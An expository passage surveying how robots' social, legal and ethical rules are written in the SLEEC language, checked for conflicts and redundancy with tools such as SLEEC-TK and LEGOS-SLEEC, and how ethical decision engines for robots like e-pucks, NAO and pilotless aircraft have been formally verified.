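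Deontic logic can also describe what a robot should do after it has broken a rule. A hospital might want its robot never to wake a sleeping patient, and to apologise if it does. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) encodes robot laws in a deontic logic where breaking an obligation triggers a fallback obligation, and breaking the fallback can trigger another. In the SLEEC language, "otherwise" can introduce a fallback for a missed deadline but cannot be attached to a prohibition, so the hospital would need a separate rule triggered by waking the patient.

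Some deontic logics also allow explicit permissions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes exceptions in which a permission suspends an obligation, so that ignoring the obligation is not a violation. The SLEEC language has no such permissions, so Rule4's temperature defeater cannot suspend the drone's other alarm rule.

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) calls the formalisation of deontic logic "difficult and controversial". One practical problem is deriving a duty that applies now from a general rule, for instance deriving "be quiet" from "if the patient is asleep, be quiet" and "the patient is asleep". A robot has to do this all the time, but according to *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026), it is difficult in an otherwise elegant family of deontic logics. It is easy in the SLEEC language because every rule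 has a trigger. For a group that includes nurses and lawyers, a language they can read probably matters more than the extra operators.

### What language models add

People who write rules leave out what seems obvious to them. For example, one rule might tell a robot with a low battery to mute its notifications, while another tells it to send the user a warning. The conflict is obvious to a person, but a program that treats the two responses as unrelated names cannot detect it. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to propose such missing relations for nine systems, including ALMI and a hospital triage robot. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist reviewed the proposals.

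GPT-4 proposed 103 relations, and most of the reviewers accepted 53 of them. Adding these to the rules exposed 13 new problems (six conflicts and seven redundant rules), all of which the reviewers considered genuine. The reviews were worthwhile, as they took only 4 to 30 minutes per system. However, nine of the 13 problems came from the triage robot, and 19 of the 25 relations proposed for a driverless car were wrong. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 and would probably make fewer mistakes, but people would still need to review the proposals. The reviewers also co-wrote the paper, although they did not help to develop the technique.

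The same paper offers some evidence on the elicitation method. A philosopher and a psychologist wrote rules for a health-monitoring phone app without guidance and produced 19 rules with no conflicts. A lawyer and a doctor followed the steps of Townsend and colleagues for a robot that supports people with dementia and produced 57 rules with 24 conflicts. The pairs then swapped systems and used guidance together with automatic checking. This gave 28 rules for the app and 26 for the robot, with no conflicts left, but took at least twice as long as guidance alone. The method seems to draw out more concerns than people think of unaided, but also more contradictions. Each group had only two people, though, so the differences might come from the people rather than the method.

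Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, use a language model later, after a checker has found a conflict. The checker prints a counterexample as a string of events and clock ticks, which means little to most ethicists. The language model explains the counterexample in plain English and suggests two repairs.

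Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each tried to repair four faulty rules within 25 minutes. Each group repaired all four with the model and two without it. Both groups used the model first, so practice should have helped them when they worked without it, which makes the result more convincing. Participants reported syntax errors in some of the model's suggestions. A suggestion can also remove a conflict by dropping a protection that someone wanted, so the experts still have to decide whether they agree with it.

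### When the stand-in is not the principle

The main objection to this approach is that a robot can violate the principle while satisfying the proxy. Under R3, for example, a person who is unconscious on the floor cannot assent, so humanAssents is false and the robot is forbidden to call for help. The prohibition ends after four minutes, but R3 doesn't then require a call. The defeater is meant to protect people's choices, but the robot could fail to call an ambulance for someone who is unable to choose.

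Calinescu and colleagues use this case themselves and reply that stakeholders should revise the rule. They add a measure, userResponsive, so that the prohibition applies only to someone who can answer. The robot then needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting a response. Townsend and colleagues likewise never claimed that rules about privacy capture everything privacy means. They think applying a principle always takes judgement, and that people should expect to revise both the rules and their understanding of the principle.

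This is a reasonable defence of writing rules down. A careful reader of R3 can find the fault, whereas an instruction to "respect the user's autonomy" would leave it hidden in the robot's software. But the new measure is also a proxy. Someone confused after hitting their head may answer the robot and refuse help without understanding the danger, and that answer counts as a valid refusal under the revised rule. This could easily happen with ALMI, because its intended users have cognitive impairments.

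Revision also fixes only the failures someone has noticed. Townsend and colleagues recall Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and suggest stopping when further changes would no longer increase anyone's confidence. When that point comes depends heavily on who takes part. A group without a carer might never think of the confused patient, and would then stop too early.

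Revision sometimes fails because people cannot agree on the rules or because the robot would need an ability that nobody can build. Calinescu and colleagues say the developers should then cancel the robot, and they consider this a positive outcome.

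## How do tools check the rules and the robot's design?

Faults between rules are harder to spot than faults in a single rule, because two sensible rules may be impossible to follow together, and thirty rules make 435 pairs to check. Even if the rules are consistent, the robot's software may not follow them. Researchers have built tools for both problems. *Toolkit for specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes SLEEC-TK, which compares rules in pairs and then checks a robot's design against each rule. LEGOS-SLEEC examines a whole set of rules at once but does not check designs.

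### Turning rules into processes

SLEEC-TK first translates every rule into tock-CSP. CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes) is a mathematical language for describing which sequences of events a system allows. Tock-CSP adds an event named tock that marks the passing of one unit of time, which is one second in SLEEC-TK.

Take the drone rule that requires an alarm within two seconds if the camera starts with a person nearby. Getir Yaman and colleagues translate it into a process with three steps:

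1. Wait for CameraStart.
2. Read personNearby before any tock can happen. If nobody is near, go back to step 1.
3. Allow at most two tocks before SoundAlarm, then go back to step 1.

The sequence "camera starts, person near, tock, alarm" fits this process, but "camera starts, person near, tock, tock, tock" does not. A prohibition becomes a wait, during which the process lets time pass but blocks the forbidden event.

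### Finding two rules that conflict

SLEEC-TK passes the processes to FDR, a model checker for CSP. FDR runs two rules side by side with the same values for their measures. An event that both rules mention can happen only when both processes accept it. The rules do not conflict if, whatever has happened so far, some event other than a tock can still follow. If FDR reaches a point from which nothing can happen, or nothing but tocks, it prints the sequence that led there as a counterexample. The tool skips pairs with no event in common, since such rules cannot block each other.

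In an example from Getir Yaman and colleagues, one rule sends the drone home within a minute if its battery is critical and the temperature is below 25 degrees. Another forbids it to go home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm, because the operators may be standing there. In FDR's counterexample, the battery becomes critical at 20 degrees, the alarm sounds 13 seconds later, and another 47 seconds pass. The first rule's minute is now up, so no more time can pass until the drone goes home. But the second rule forbids going home for another 253 seconds, so nothing can happen and the rules conflict.

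ALMI, the home-care robot, has a similar problem. Under its rule R2, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Under R3, if the user falls and does not assent to a call, the robot must not call for four minutes. Count time in minutes from the fall, and let the smoke alarm sound at time s. R2 then requires a call between s and s + 2, while R3 forbids calls between 0 and 4. No behaviour satisfies both rules if the whole of the first period lies inside the second, which happens when

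s ≥ 0 and s + 2 < 4, that is, when 0 ≤ s < 2.

| Smoke alarm after the fall | R2 requires a call by | When can the robot call under a 4-minute ban? | When can it call under a 1-minute ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| at once | minute 2 | never | minutes 1 to 2 |
| 1 minute | minute 3 | never | minutes 1 to 3 |
| 3 minutes | minute 5 | minutes 4 to 5 | minutes 3 to 5 |

A call at exactly two minutes, when the ban ends, satisfies both rules in SLEEC-TK, but LEGOS-SLEEC counts that instant as part of the ban.

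Calinescu and colleagues propose shortening the ban to one minute. This works for every alarm that follows the fall. The ban ends by one minute after the fall, and R2's deadline is at least two minutes after the fall, so the robot has at least a minute to call.

The shorter ban does not fully solve the problem when the events happen in the opposite order. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds, and the robot has not yet called when the user falls 90 seconds later and refuses help. R2 leaves 30 seconds for the call, but the new ban lasts 60. This has the same form as the drone's counterexample, so it still counts as a conflict under the definition. Shortening the ban further would only make the conflict rarer. A robot that calls as soon as it hears the alarm avoids the conflict, but R2 allows it to wait. Calinescu and colleagues also describe a safeguard in ALMI's control software that lets a smoke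 alarm override the ban on calls. It would be better to put that exception in R3 as well, where the people who approve the rules can see it.

### Redundant rules and doubtful conflicts

FDR also checks for redundant rules, which add nothing to what another rule already requires. For example, one drone rule requires an alarm when the camera starts near a person, and another requires the same alarm within two seconds. Every sequence that satisfies the stricter rule also satisfies the looser one, so the team can delete the looser one. Redundancy does no harm by itself, but if someone later changes one rule and forgets the other, the two could conflict.

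Some conflicts that FDR reports depend on how the translation works. Getir Yaman and colleagues give two rules for a critical battery that contain the same conditions but swap the responses. When a person is near and the temperature is 33 degrees, one rule requires the drone to go home and the other requires it to sound the alarm, both without a deadline. FDR reports a conflict because, in the translation, each rule blocks the other's response until its own has happened, so both wait forever. Most people would think the drone could sound the alarm and then go home. LEGOS-SLEEC lets several events happen at once, so it would accept a drone that does both. FDR's warning may still be useful, since the people who wrote the two rules evidently disagree about what matters most.

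### Checking the whole set at once

Comparing pairs misses problems that need three rules. Feng and colleagues give an example about curtains:

- When the user asks for open curtains, open them within 30 minutes, unless the user is underdressed.
- When the user asks for open curtains, signal that they are about to open, unless the user is underdressed.
- After the signal, open the curtains within 20 minutes.

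In their version of the language, a response without a deadline must happen immediately, so the signal comes at once and the curtains open within 20 minutes. The other two rules together make the first redundant, but neither does so alone. If the last rule allowed 40 minutes, the first would no longer be redundant.

LEGOS-SLEEC finds such cases by translating all the rules into first-order logic, which can make statements about "every" event and about "some" event. The first curtain rule becomes

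for every request r made while the user is not underdressed, there is an opening o with time(r) ≤ time(o) ≤ time(r) + 30.

A program then searches for a timeline of events and measures that makes a set of such statements true. To test whether a rule is redundant, it looks for a timeline that obeys all the other rules but breaks this one. If none exists, the rule is redundant, and the program produces a proof. The tool uses the proof to find and highlight the clauses that make the rule redundant.

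LEGOS-SLEEC distinguishes rules that always conflict from rules that conflict only in some situations. A rule to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request always conflicts with a rule to keep them closed for 40 minutes after the request. ALMI's rules conflict only if a fall without assent and a smoke alarm occur close together. To find such a situation, LEGOS-SLEEC looks for a moment when a rule starts to apply but another rule already blocks its response. It can miss conflicts that arise less directly, so an empty report does not prove that there are none.

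### Rules that allow too much or too little

Rules can be bad even if they don't conflict. LEGOS-SLEEC therefore lets people describe behaviour that the rules should prevent, called a concern, and behaviour that the rules must allow because it is the robot's purpose. The rules are insufficient if some timeline obeys them all but still contains the concern, and over-restrictive if no timeline that obeys them all contains the desired behaviour.

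Suppose a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. The team also wants it to be able to stay with a fallen user for half an hour. The rules are over-restrictive because they force the robot to leave within 25 minutes of the fall.

R3's ban on calls for an unconscious person is a defect of the same kind. The team can expose it by asking the tool for a timeline with a fall, no assent, and a call within four minutes. R3 forbids the call for those four minutes, so the tool finds no such timeline. If the team enters "a fall, no assent, and no call within four minutes" as a concern, the tool finds a matching timeline, and the rules count as insufficient.

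The original rules cannot distinguish someone who is awake and says no from someone who is unconscious, so neither result means that R3 is wrong for the person who is awake. Once R3 includes the measure userResponsive, the robot must call within four minutes for anyone who does not respond.

LEGOS-SLEEC could not have found this problem by itself. Someone had to realise that a person might be unconscious and so unable to assent. The tool then works out what the rules imply for that case, including effects of other rules that people might overlook. A conflict check doesn't need a person to suggest such a case, because an impossible demand is a fault whatever the robot is for.

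### What the check of nine systems found

Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, including a dressing robot, a hospital triage robot, a driverless car and ALMI. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules for them. The tool took about 20 to 50 seconds per system on a laptop.

The paper's abstract reports 62 problems, but its detailed results add up to 68:

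| Problem | Number found |
|---|---|
| Conflicts that arise only in some situations | 20 |
| Conflicts that always arise | 0 |
| Redundant rules | 8 |
| Over-restrictive rules | 2 |
| Insufficient rules | 38 |

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the tool, reports only 40 problems for 233 rules, so the total is uncertain. More than half of the problems in the detailed results are missing protections. This fits the stakeholders' repairs, in which 60% of changes added a rule and only 10% deleted one.

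People need software to find these conflicts because each involved two or three rules and arose only when two or three measures, out of 20 to 33, had particular values. The stakeholders had already reviewed the rules by hand, which probably explains why no rules conflicted in every situation. They said using the tool from the start would have saved them at least ten hours.

The insufficiencies needed more discussion. The stakeholders dismissed six further reports because the concern was too general. In one case, they debated whether patients should be able to disconnect the sensors that track their health. A logic program cannot answer that question, but the tool's report led them to consider it.

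The evidence is limited because the stakeholders also co-wrote the paper, though they had not developed the tool, and because no comparison group worked without it. Rules that nobody had reviewed would probably contain more faults.

Kolyakov and colleagues later simplified the explanations. For an ALMI conflict, the old version listed 15 measures, while the new one lists only the three that people used. All four people who resolved conflicts with both versions were faster with the new one, but part of the difference is because it also completes rules as users type.

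### Checking a design against the rules

Once the rules are in order, engineers can use SLEEC-TK to check whether a robot's design obeys them. The design must be in RoboChart, a notation for drawing control software as state machines. A state machine has states, such as "idle" or "dressing", and transitions between them, each with the event or condition that triggers it. RoboChart also has clocks and deadlines. Its companion tool, RoboTool, translates the diagram into tock-CSP so that FDR can compare the design directly with a rule.

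The design conforms to a rule if the rule allows every sequence of events the design can produce. FDR ignores events that the rule does not mention, because the robot will do many things that have nothing to do with the rule. The measures must also have the same values in the rule and the design.

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the check with an imagined design for ALMI, in which engineers let the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. One tock is a minute. The robot tells the user that it is mealtime and starts fetching ingredients, and then the user falls. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the ingredients and another two to register the user's assent and call for support. This breaks R3, which allows four minutes. The design also leaves assent until the last moment, when a user who could have answered at first might be unconscious.

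The violation comes from a decision that looks harmless on the diagram, since finishing one task before starting another is usually good practice.

Existing tools generate code from RoboChart diagrams, so a design that passes the checks can also be used to produce the program. This avoids the kind of hand translation that weakened the proofs about the debris-grasping arm, though the result still depends on the measures being right.

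### The firefighting drone

Getir Yaman and colleagues tested SLEEC-TK on the drone and on a robot that helps people get dressed. Five experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology supplied rules, and the researchers added some of their own.

| | Drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at the start | 17 | 21 |
| Conflicting pairs | 8 | 3 |
| Redundant pairs | 22 | 6 |
| Rules after repair | 9 | 16 |
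| Rules checked against the design | 2 | 5 |
| Rules violated | 1 | 1 |
| Time for the design check | 14 seconds | 863 seconds (for four rules) |

The experts confirmed that every reported conflict and redundancy was real. The drone can do only a few things, so several experts wrote much the same rule for it, which is why its rules had so many redundancies.

The drone's design starts the camera when the temperature is high and the wind is not strong. It then checks every second for people and sounds the alarm if it finds someone. If the battery becomes critical, the drone flies home. One of the experts' rules makes an exception to this:

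`when BatteryCritical then GoHome unless personNearby and temperature > MAX_TEMP then SoundAlarm`

After a battery warning, the drone must sound its alarm instead of leaving if a person is near a probable fire. The design violates this rule because it does not check for people again after the warning. The drone may already have sounded the alarm when it first saw the person, but that does not satisfy the rule. Getir Yaman and colleagues conclude that the design has to change.

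In another case, the design broke a rule that the drone must not go home within five minutes of an alarm. In the counterexample, the alarm sounds, the battery becomes critically low a second later and the drone goes home. While repairing the rules, the experts limited this one to times when the battery is charged, and the design satisfies the new version. The change seems sensible, since a drone that hovers for five minutes on a critically low battery may fall on someone.

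The researchers check a rule only if the design includes every event it mentions, so just two of the nine remaining drone rules went through the design check. One excluded rule requires the drone to spray water on a confirmed fire, which the drone cannot do in this simplified design. Excluding it is reasonable for an early model but would be dangerous for a finished robot, because a rule the robot cannot obey would never appear in the list of violations. A team would need to list such rules separately and either add the missing ability or justify its absence.

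### The dressing robot

The dressing robot's three conflicts arose because different experts had written the same rule with different names for the robot's abilities, and they resolved each conflict by deleting one version. Removing three rules and tidying up the rest also dealt with the redundancies. This suggests that a shared list of names would prevent many problems before any checking. Because the conflicts came from naming, they are not evidence that the tool can find a real clash of values.

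The design has two state machines that run at the same time, one for dressing and one that watches for falls. It satisfied four of the five rules that the researchers checked, including this one:

`when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 1 minutes unless not assentToSupportCalls unless emergency`

Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that the robot needs the user's assent to call support if there is no emergency. But the rule as written requires nothing in an emergency, so a robot that ignored the fall would satisfy it. This is because the last defeater that holds wins in the SLEEC language, and "unless emergency" has no response attached. In the alternative reading by Troquard and colleagues, each "unless" is an exception to the one before, so an emergency would cancel the exception for refusal and the robot would have to call. FDR verified the rule that the experts wrote, which is probably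 not the rule they meant. An insufficiency check might have revealed the mistake if someone had entered "a fall in an emergency, and no call" as a concern.

The design violated a rule about abandoned dressing attempts. After the user or the robot gives up, they have two minutes to agree to try again. If they don't, the robot must call support, provided the user assents. In the counterexample, the user falls, a dressing attempt starts anyway, and the robot places a call with the user's assent. Then the user or the robot abandons the dressing. The design requires the call to go through within 60 seconds, but the rule blocks it for two minutes. A person who reviewed the two state machines separately would be unlikely to think of this sequence.

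A domain expert judged the design's one-minute deadline too strict and agreed to relax it. This fix looks doubtful, because the rule about falls also requires support within a minute. With a longer deadline, the robot could satisfy the dressing rule but break the fall rule.

The real problem seems to be a conflict between the two rules. After a fall and an abandoned dressing attempt, one rule requires the robot to call for support within a minute, while the other makes it wait two minutes unless the user agrees to try again. The conflict check passed this pair because the user could always agree, which would allow the call. But the robot cannot make the user agree, and someone lying on the floor may not want to continue getting dressed. The definition of conflict does not distinguish events the robot controls from events that depend on other people. Letting a fall cancel the two-minute wait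 would be a better repair.

The York group still uses the dressing robot as its teaching example. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) uses it in a tutorial on the whole procedure, from eliciting rules to checking a design.

### Why longer deadlines take longer to check

The dressing robot's 21 rules make 210 pairs, but only 49 needed checking because the rules in each of the other pairs had nothing in common. The time to find conflicts grew roughly in proportion to the number of pairs, but finding redundancies took exponentially longer as the problem grew.

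Getir Yaman and colleagues multiplied every deadline by two, four and eight to see how longer deadlines affect the checks. They ran the checks on a large server and stopped any that reached six hours.

| Deadlines | Longest time to check a set for conflicts and redundancies |
|---|---|
| as written | 2,300 seconds (38 minutes) |
| doubled | 5,517 seconds (92 minutes) |
| four times as long | 19,123 seconds (5.3 hours) |
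| eight times as long | redundancy check of all 49 pairs unfinished after six hours |

The clock ticks cause this. A two-minute deadline is 120 tocks, and the process has to count them. Counting only doubles the number of states when the deadline doubles, but the measures can also change at every tock. Two yes-or-no measures have four possible combinations of values, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible histories over two tocks, 64 over three and more than a million over ten. A checker that has to distinguish these histories soon runs out of time.

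Redundancy checks are affected more than conflict checks because they are harder to perform. FDR checks for a conflict by looking for a point where one combined process can't continue. To check for a redundancy, it has to compare two processes and establish that one allows every sequence the other allows.

A longer tock would help. ALMI's two-minute deadline and four-minute ban are both multiples of two minutes, so with a two-minute tock the ban would take two tocks instead of 240. The version of the tool that Getir Yaman and colleagues tested does not lengthen the tock in this way. The gain is smaller when a pair of rules mixes short and long times. For example, two seconds and five minutes would still need 150 tocks. Teams can also check different pairs on different computers at the same time, or tell the checker which combinations of measures are impossible.

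In LEGOS-SLEEC, a deadline is a number in an inequality, so changing 30 minutes to 300 does not add hundreds of states. This makes it attractive for rules about consent or data storage, where the times may run to days. Getir Yaman and colleagues chose tock-CSP because the same translation also lets the model checker FDR check the design. That check can also become slow, mainly when the design is large, and FDR is not optimised for models with clocks. For designs too large for FDR, Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest theorem proving, simulation and testing.

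## Can a robot's choice between harms be verified?

SLEEC rules cover situations people have anticipated, but sometimes every action open to a robot harms someone, and it still has to pick one. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an ethical governor for military robots, a component that checks each plan before the robot carries it out and blocks any that breaks an ethical constraint. A component that only blocks plans can stop a robot from doing harm, but it can't make the robot step in when something else puts someone in danger.

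### A robot that predicts harm

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a small robot that steps in to protect a person from harm. Its software includes a consequence engine, which simulates the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby for each action the robot could take next. The engine then scores the predicted harm to the robot and to the person separately, with 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for falling into a hole.

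In their example, a person is walking towards a hole, and the robot has four options:

| Robot's action | Harm to robot | Harm to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | the robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | the person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action with the lowest score for the person, which here means bumping into them before they reach the hole. Winfield and colleagues compare this to Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, under which a robot must not injure people or let them come to harm through its inaction.

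They tested the idea with e-pucks, which are small mobile robots. A second e-puck played the person, and the hole was a marked area that this e-puck could not detect. Every half second, the ethical robot simulated about 30 possible moves, each 10 seconds ahead. Because there were so many moves, the team replaced the table of scores with a formula that favoured moves towards the robot's goal and, more strongly, moves towards anyone in danger. The "person" was programmed to avoid obstacles, so it turned away from the hole when the robot got in its way.

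With one "person", the robot succeeded in every run. The team then sent two towards the hole from equal distances in 33 runs. The robot saved both in 3 runs (9%), one in 16 and neither in 14, so it saved at least one in about 58%.

In a blog post with the same title, Winfield (2014) explains that in the 14 failures the robot had time to save one of them. But it started towards one, almost immediately turned towards the other, and lost too much time. It made a new decision every half second, and nothing made it keep to the previous decision. The successes depended on small accidental differences in when and where the robots started.

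The team added no rule for breaking the tie because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a good reason not to program a preference for one kind of person over another. But the robot could toss a coin once and keep to the result, which would favour neither person and would probably save one of them.

### Rewriting the engine for a model checker

Trials like these cover only the runs that people have time to stage. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, therefore tried to prove that the engine chooses correctly. They used AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), a model checker for agent programs. It runs the actual program, then returns to each point where something different could have happened and runs the program again from there, until it has covered every possibility. The properties it checks can refer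 to what the agent believes as well as to what happens.

The original engine was a Python program, which AJPF cannot check, so the team wrote a new one as an agent program. It filters the robot's actions in order of who matters most:

1. For each action, add up the predicted harm to humans, and keep only the actions with the lowest total.
2. Of those, keep only the actions with the least harm to the robot.

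The robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal. In the table above, step 1 leaves only "ahead and right". Step 2 matters when several actions are equally good for the person. The 2014 rule, as written, would allow any of them, including one that destroys the robot. Because the harms are added up, three collisions (12) count as worse than one fall (10), which may or may not be what people want.

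AJPF needs a world with a limited number of states, so the team replaced the laboratory floor with a 5-by-5 grid. The hole is in the centre, and the robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step the robot can move in a straight line to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that no human ever falls into the hole, because in this model a human sometimes does. The hole can lie between the robot and a human who is about to fall, in which case the robot would fall in before reaching the human.

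The team then proved a weaker property for each of the two humans: if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, that human does not fall. The property holds for both because the robot in the model never has to choose between them, as it might if it could reach both but had time to save only one. Its first move is always to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, and whenever both humans are then in danger, the hole blocks its way to the second. The proof therefore does not cover the dilemma in which the real robot dithered.

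Dennis and colleagues also passed the model to PRISM, a model checker that computes probabilities. The first human never falls, while the second falls with probability 0.71875. The reason is again the robot's opening move to the far corner, and the team expected a different result if the robot had chosen at random between equally good squares. On the grid the robot can cross the whole board in one step and the humans stop and start at random, whereas the e-pucks drove steadily, so the figure does not estimate how often a real robot would fail.

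### Checking the engine alone

To get a result that did not depend on the grid, the team took the grid away. They gave the engine four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human is in a collision, or the robot is. That makes 16 combinations for one action and 16 × 16 × 16 × 16 = 65,536 for all four. AJPF tried every one and proved properties such as these:

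- If the engine selects an action that it predicts will put a human in the hole, every other action would do so too.
- If it selects an action that puts the robot in the hole, every other action would put the robot or a human in the hole, or involve a human in a collision.

This result is more useful than the ones about the grid because it holds wherever the robot is. It shows that the engine follows its stated priorities, whether or not they are right. Under the second property, for instance, the robot may drive into a hole to avoid gently bumping someone. That seems acceptable for an e-puck but less so for a robot carrying a patient's medicine. If the team had ranked robots above humans and written the properties to match, AJPF would have proved those too.

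The result also depends on the engine's predictions. If the simulation wrongly predicts that a person is safe, that person can fall even though the engine follows its priorities perfectly. The engine also evaluates only one action ahead, so it can't detect when a harmless move will leave it with only harmful ones. For example, moving to the far corner of the grid hurts nobody but puts the robot on the wrong side of the hole.

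### Choosing the least unethical plan

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) apply a similar ranking to whole plans. They verify that their agent chooses the most ethical plan available, as far as it knows. It therefore carries out a plan that breaks an ethical principle only if it has no better one.

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, shows how this works for a pilotless aircraft. Normally, the aircraft uses plans that engineers have already checked against the rules of the air. If none of these work, it requests new ones from a separate planning program. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and each concern has a rank, with higher numbers for more serious ones.

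Suppose the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. Another aircraft, with people on board, is crossing the runway ahead, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. The planner offers three routes:

| Route | What the aircraft might hit or damage (rank) | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| Left | itself (1), runway lights (2) | 2 |
| Right | itself (1), the member of staff (3) | 3 |
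| Straight on | the aircraft with people on board (4) | 4 |

The agent compares the most serious concern that each plan violates, and if two plans tie, it prefers the one that violates fewer concerns of that rank. It therefore turns left, even though that route violates two concerns and going straight violates only one.

The method does not account for how likely or how bad a violation would be, so a tiny risk of bruising someone counts as worse than the certain loss of the aircraft. It also relies heavily on the planner. If the planner failed to detect the aircraft ahead, the agent would choose to go straight on because that option would have no concerns attached.

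The ranks are also easy to reverse by mistake. One code listing in the earlier paper gives the collision with the other aircraft rank 1 and damage to the robot's own aircraft rank 4. Under the paper's definition, where higher numbers are more serious, these ranks would make the aircraft fly straight on. The listing is presumably wrong, since the paper reports that the aircraft turns left. A property that only requires the agent to avoid the highest-ranked concern would still hold with the ranks reversed, so someone has to check the ranking itself.

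Dennis and colleagues distinguish their ranking of the aircraft's concerns from the fallback obligations of deontic logic, which apply only after a violation. The concerns all apply from the start, which suits an emergency, where the agent has to compare possible harms before causing any.

### Checking the program that runs on the robot

The 2015 proofs covered a rewritten engine, not the Python program that had controlled the e-pucks. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues tried to close this gap in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019). They wrote the ethical part of a robot's controller in Python, using a library that expresses decisions as beliefs and rules. Another program translates that part into a form AJPF can check. This avoids translation by hand, but AJPF still checks a model of the Python code rather than the code itself.

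The controller follows Asimov's three laws, which Bremner and colleagues chose because they are simple and well known, not because they recommend them. It compares the robot's options in this order:

1. how close to danger the human would end up;
2. how well the robot would carry out a human's command;
3. how close to danger the robot would end up.

The controller moves to the next criterion only if two options tie, and it treats all distances beyond a set threshold as equally safe. If the options still tie, it compares how far the robot would walk or how long it would wait for the person. When every ordinary option would leave the person too close to danger, the controller adds three options, each a point where the robot could intercept the person, so it can start a rescue that was not among the options generated by the rest of the software.

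The team tried this on two NAO humanoid robots, one of which played the human. The ethical robot kept away from a dangerous object by default but walked up to it when told to. When the "human" was also heading for danger, the robot blocked its way before obeying the command. These were demonstrations under easy conditions. There was only one "human" to save, it walked at half the robot's speed, and overhead cameras tracked everything.

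The team wrote each law as a property that could be formally checked. With two options to compare, the model had 1,192 states and AJPF proved each property in under a minute. With three options, the team gave up on the check after a week.

The cause was partly that AJPF also checked impossible situations, in which option A was better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. No option was then the best, so the controller picked none, and AJPF reported a counterexample to the property that the robot eventually chooses something. After the team excluded these circular rankings, the model had 1,708,076 states, and each of the three laws took between 64 and 77 hours to prove.

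The assumption is reasonable because the controller compares distances and times, and an ordering of numbers cannot be circular. Bremner and colleagues also point to a method for monitoring such assumptions while the robot is working. But they further assume that two options never tie exactly on walking distance or waiting time. If two options did tie on everything, the rule as published would choose neither. This is similar to the dilemma with the two e-pucks, though measured distances will rarely be exactly equal.

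A larger gap is that the check covered three options, but the rescue experiments compared five, because the two objects in the room remained possible destinations. The team considers three enough, since the controller adds three interception points. The controller compares options in pairs, so a fault that appears only with four or five seems unlikely. But going from two options to three multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400, even with the impossible cases removed, so checking five this way looks impractical. Theorem proving would probably suit this problem better, because the same argument applies to every pair, however many options there are.

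### How hard is it to judge a plan?

All of these robots choose by looking at consequences. One practical reason, according to Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, is that a robot can estimate consequences with a simulation, while it is much harder to see how to build a robot that acts on duty or virtue. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) compare six ethical principles and work out how much computation each needs to judge a plan.

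Two versions of a well-known thought experiment illustrate the principles. In both, a runaway tram is about to kill five people. In the first version, a bystander can pull a lever that diverts the tram onto a track where it will kill one man. In the second, the bystander can push a big man off a bridge, and his body will stop the tram.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Pull the lever? | Push the man? | Difficulty of judging a plan |
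|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | none of its actions is bad in itself | yes | no | easy |
| Utilitarianism | no other plan leads to a better result | yes | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | leaving out some of its actions would not have prevented any of the final harm | no | no | coNP-complete |
| Asimov's first law | no other plan would have prevented any of the final harm | no | no | PSPACE-complete |
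| No harm as a means | the goal does not depend on any of the harm | yes | no | coNP-complete |
| Double effect | its actions and goals are not bad, some goal is good, no harm is a means, and the result is good overall | yes | no | coNP-complete |

A utilitarian judges the two versions the same way. Lindner and colleagues score the five people as +5 if they live and −5 if they die, and the one man as +1 or −1. Acting gives 5 − 1 = 4 and doing nothing gives 1 − 5 = −4, whether the bystander pulls the lever or pushes the man.

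Their version of Asimov's law also forbids doing nothing, because the bystander could have prevented the five deaths. This leaves no permissible plan, so a robot bound by this law would also need a method for ranking the forbidden plans, such as the aircraft's.

Deontology is easy to check because the program only looks up a rating for each action, but a person has to supply those ratings. Lindner and colleagues rate pushing as −1 and pulling the lever as 0, so they have settled the deontological answer before the program starts, and the program does not check whether the ratings are morally right.

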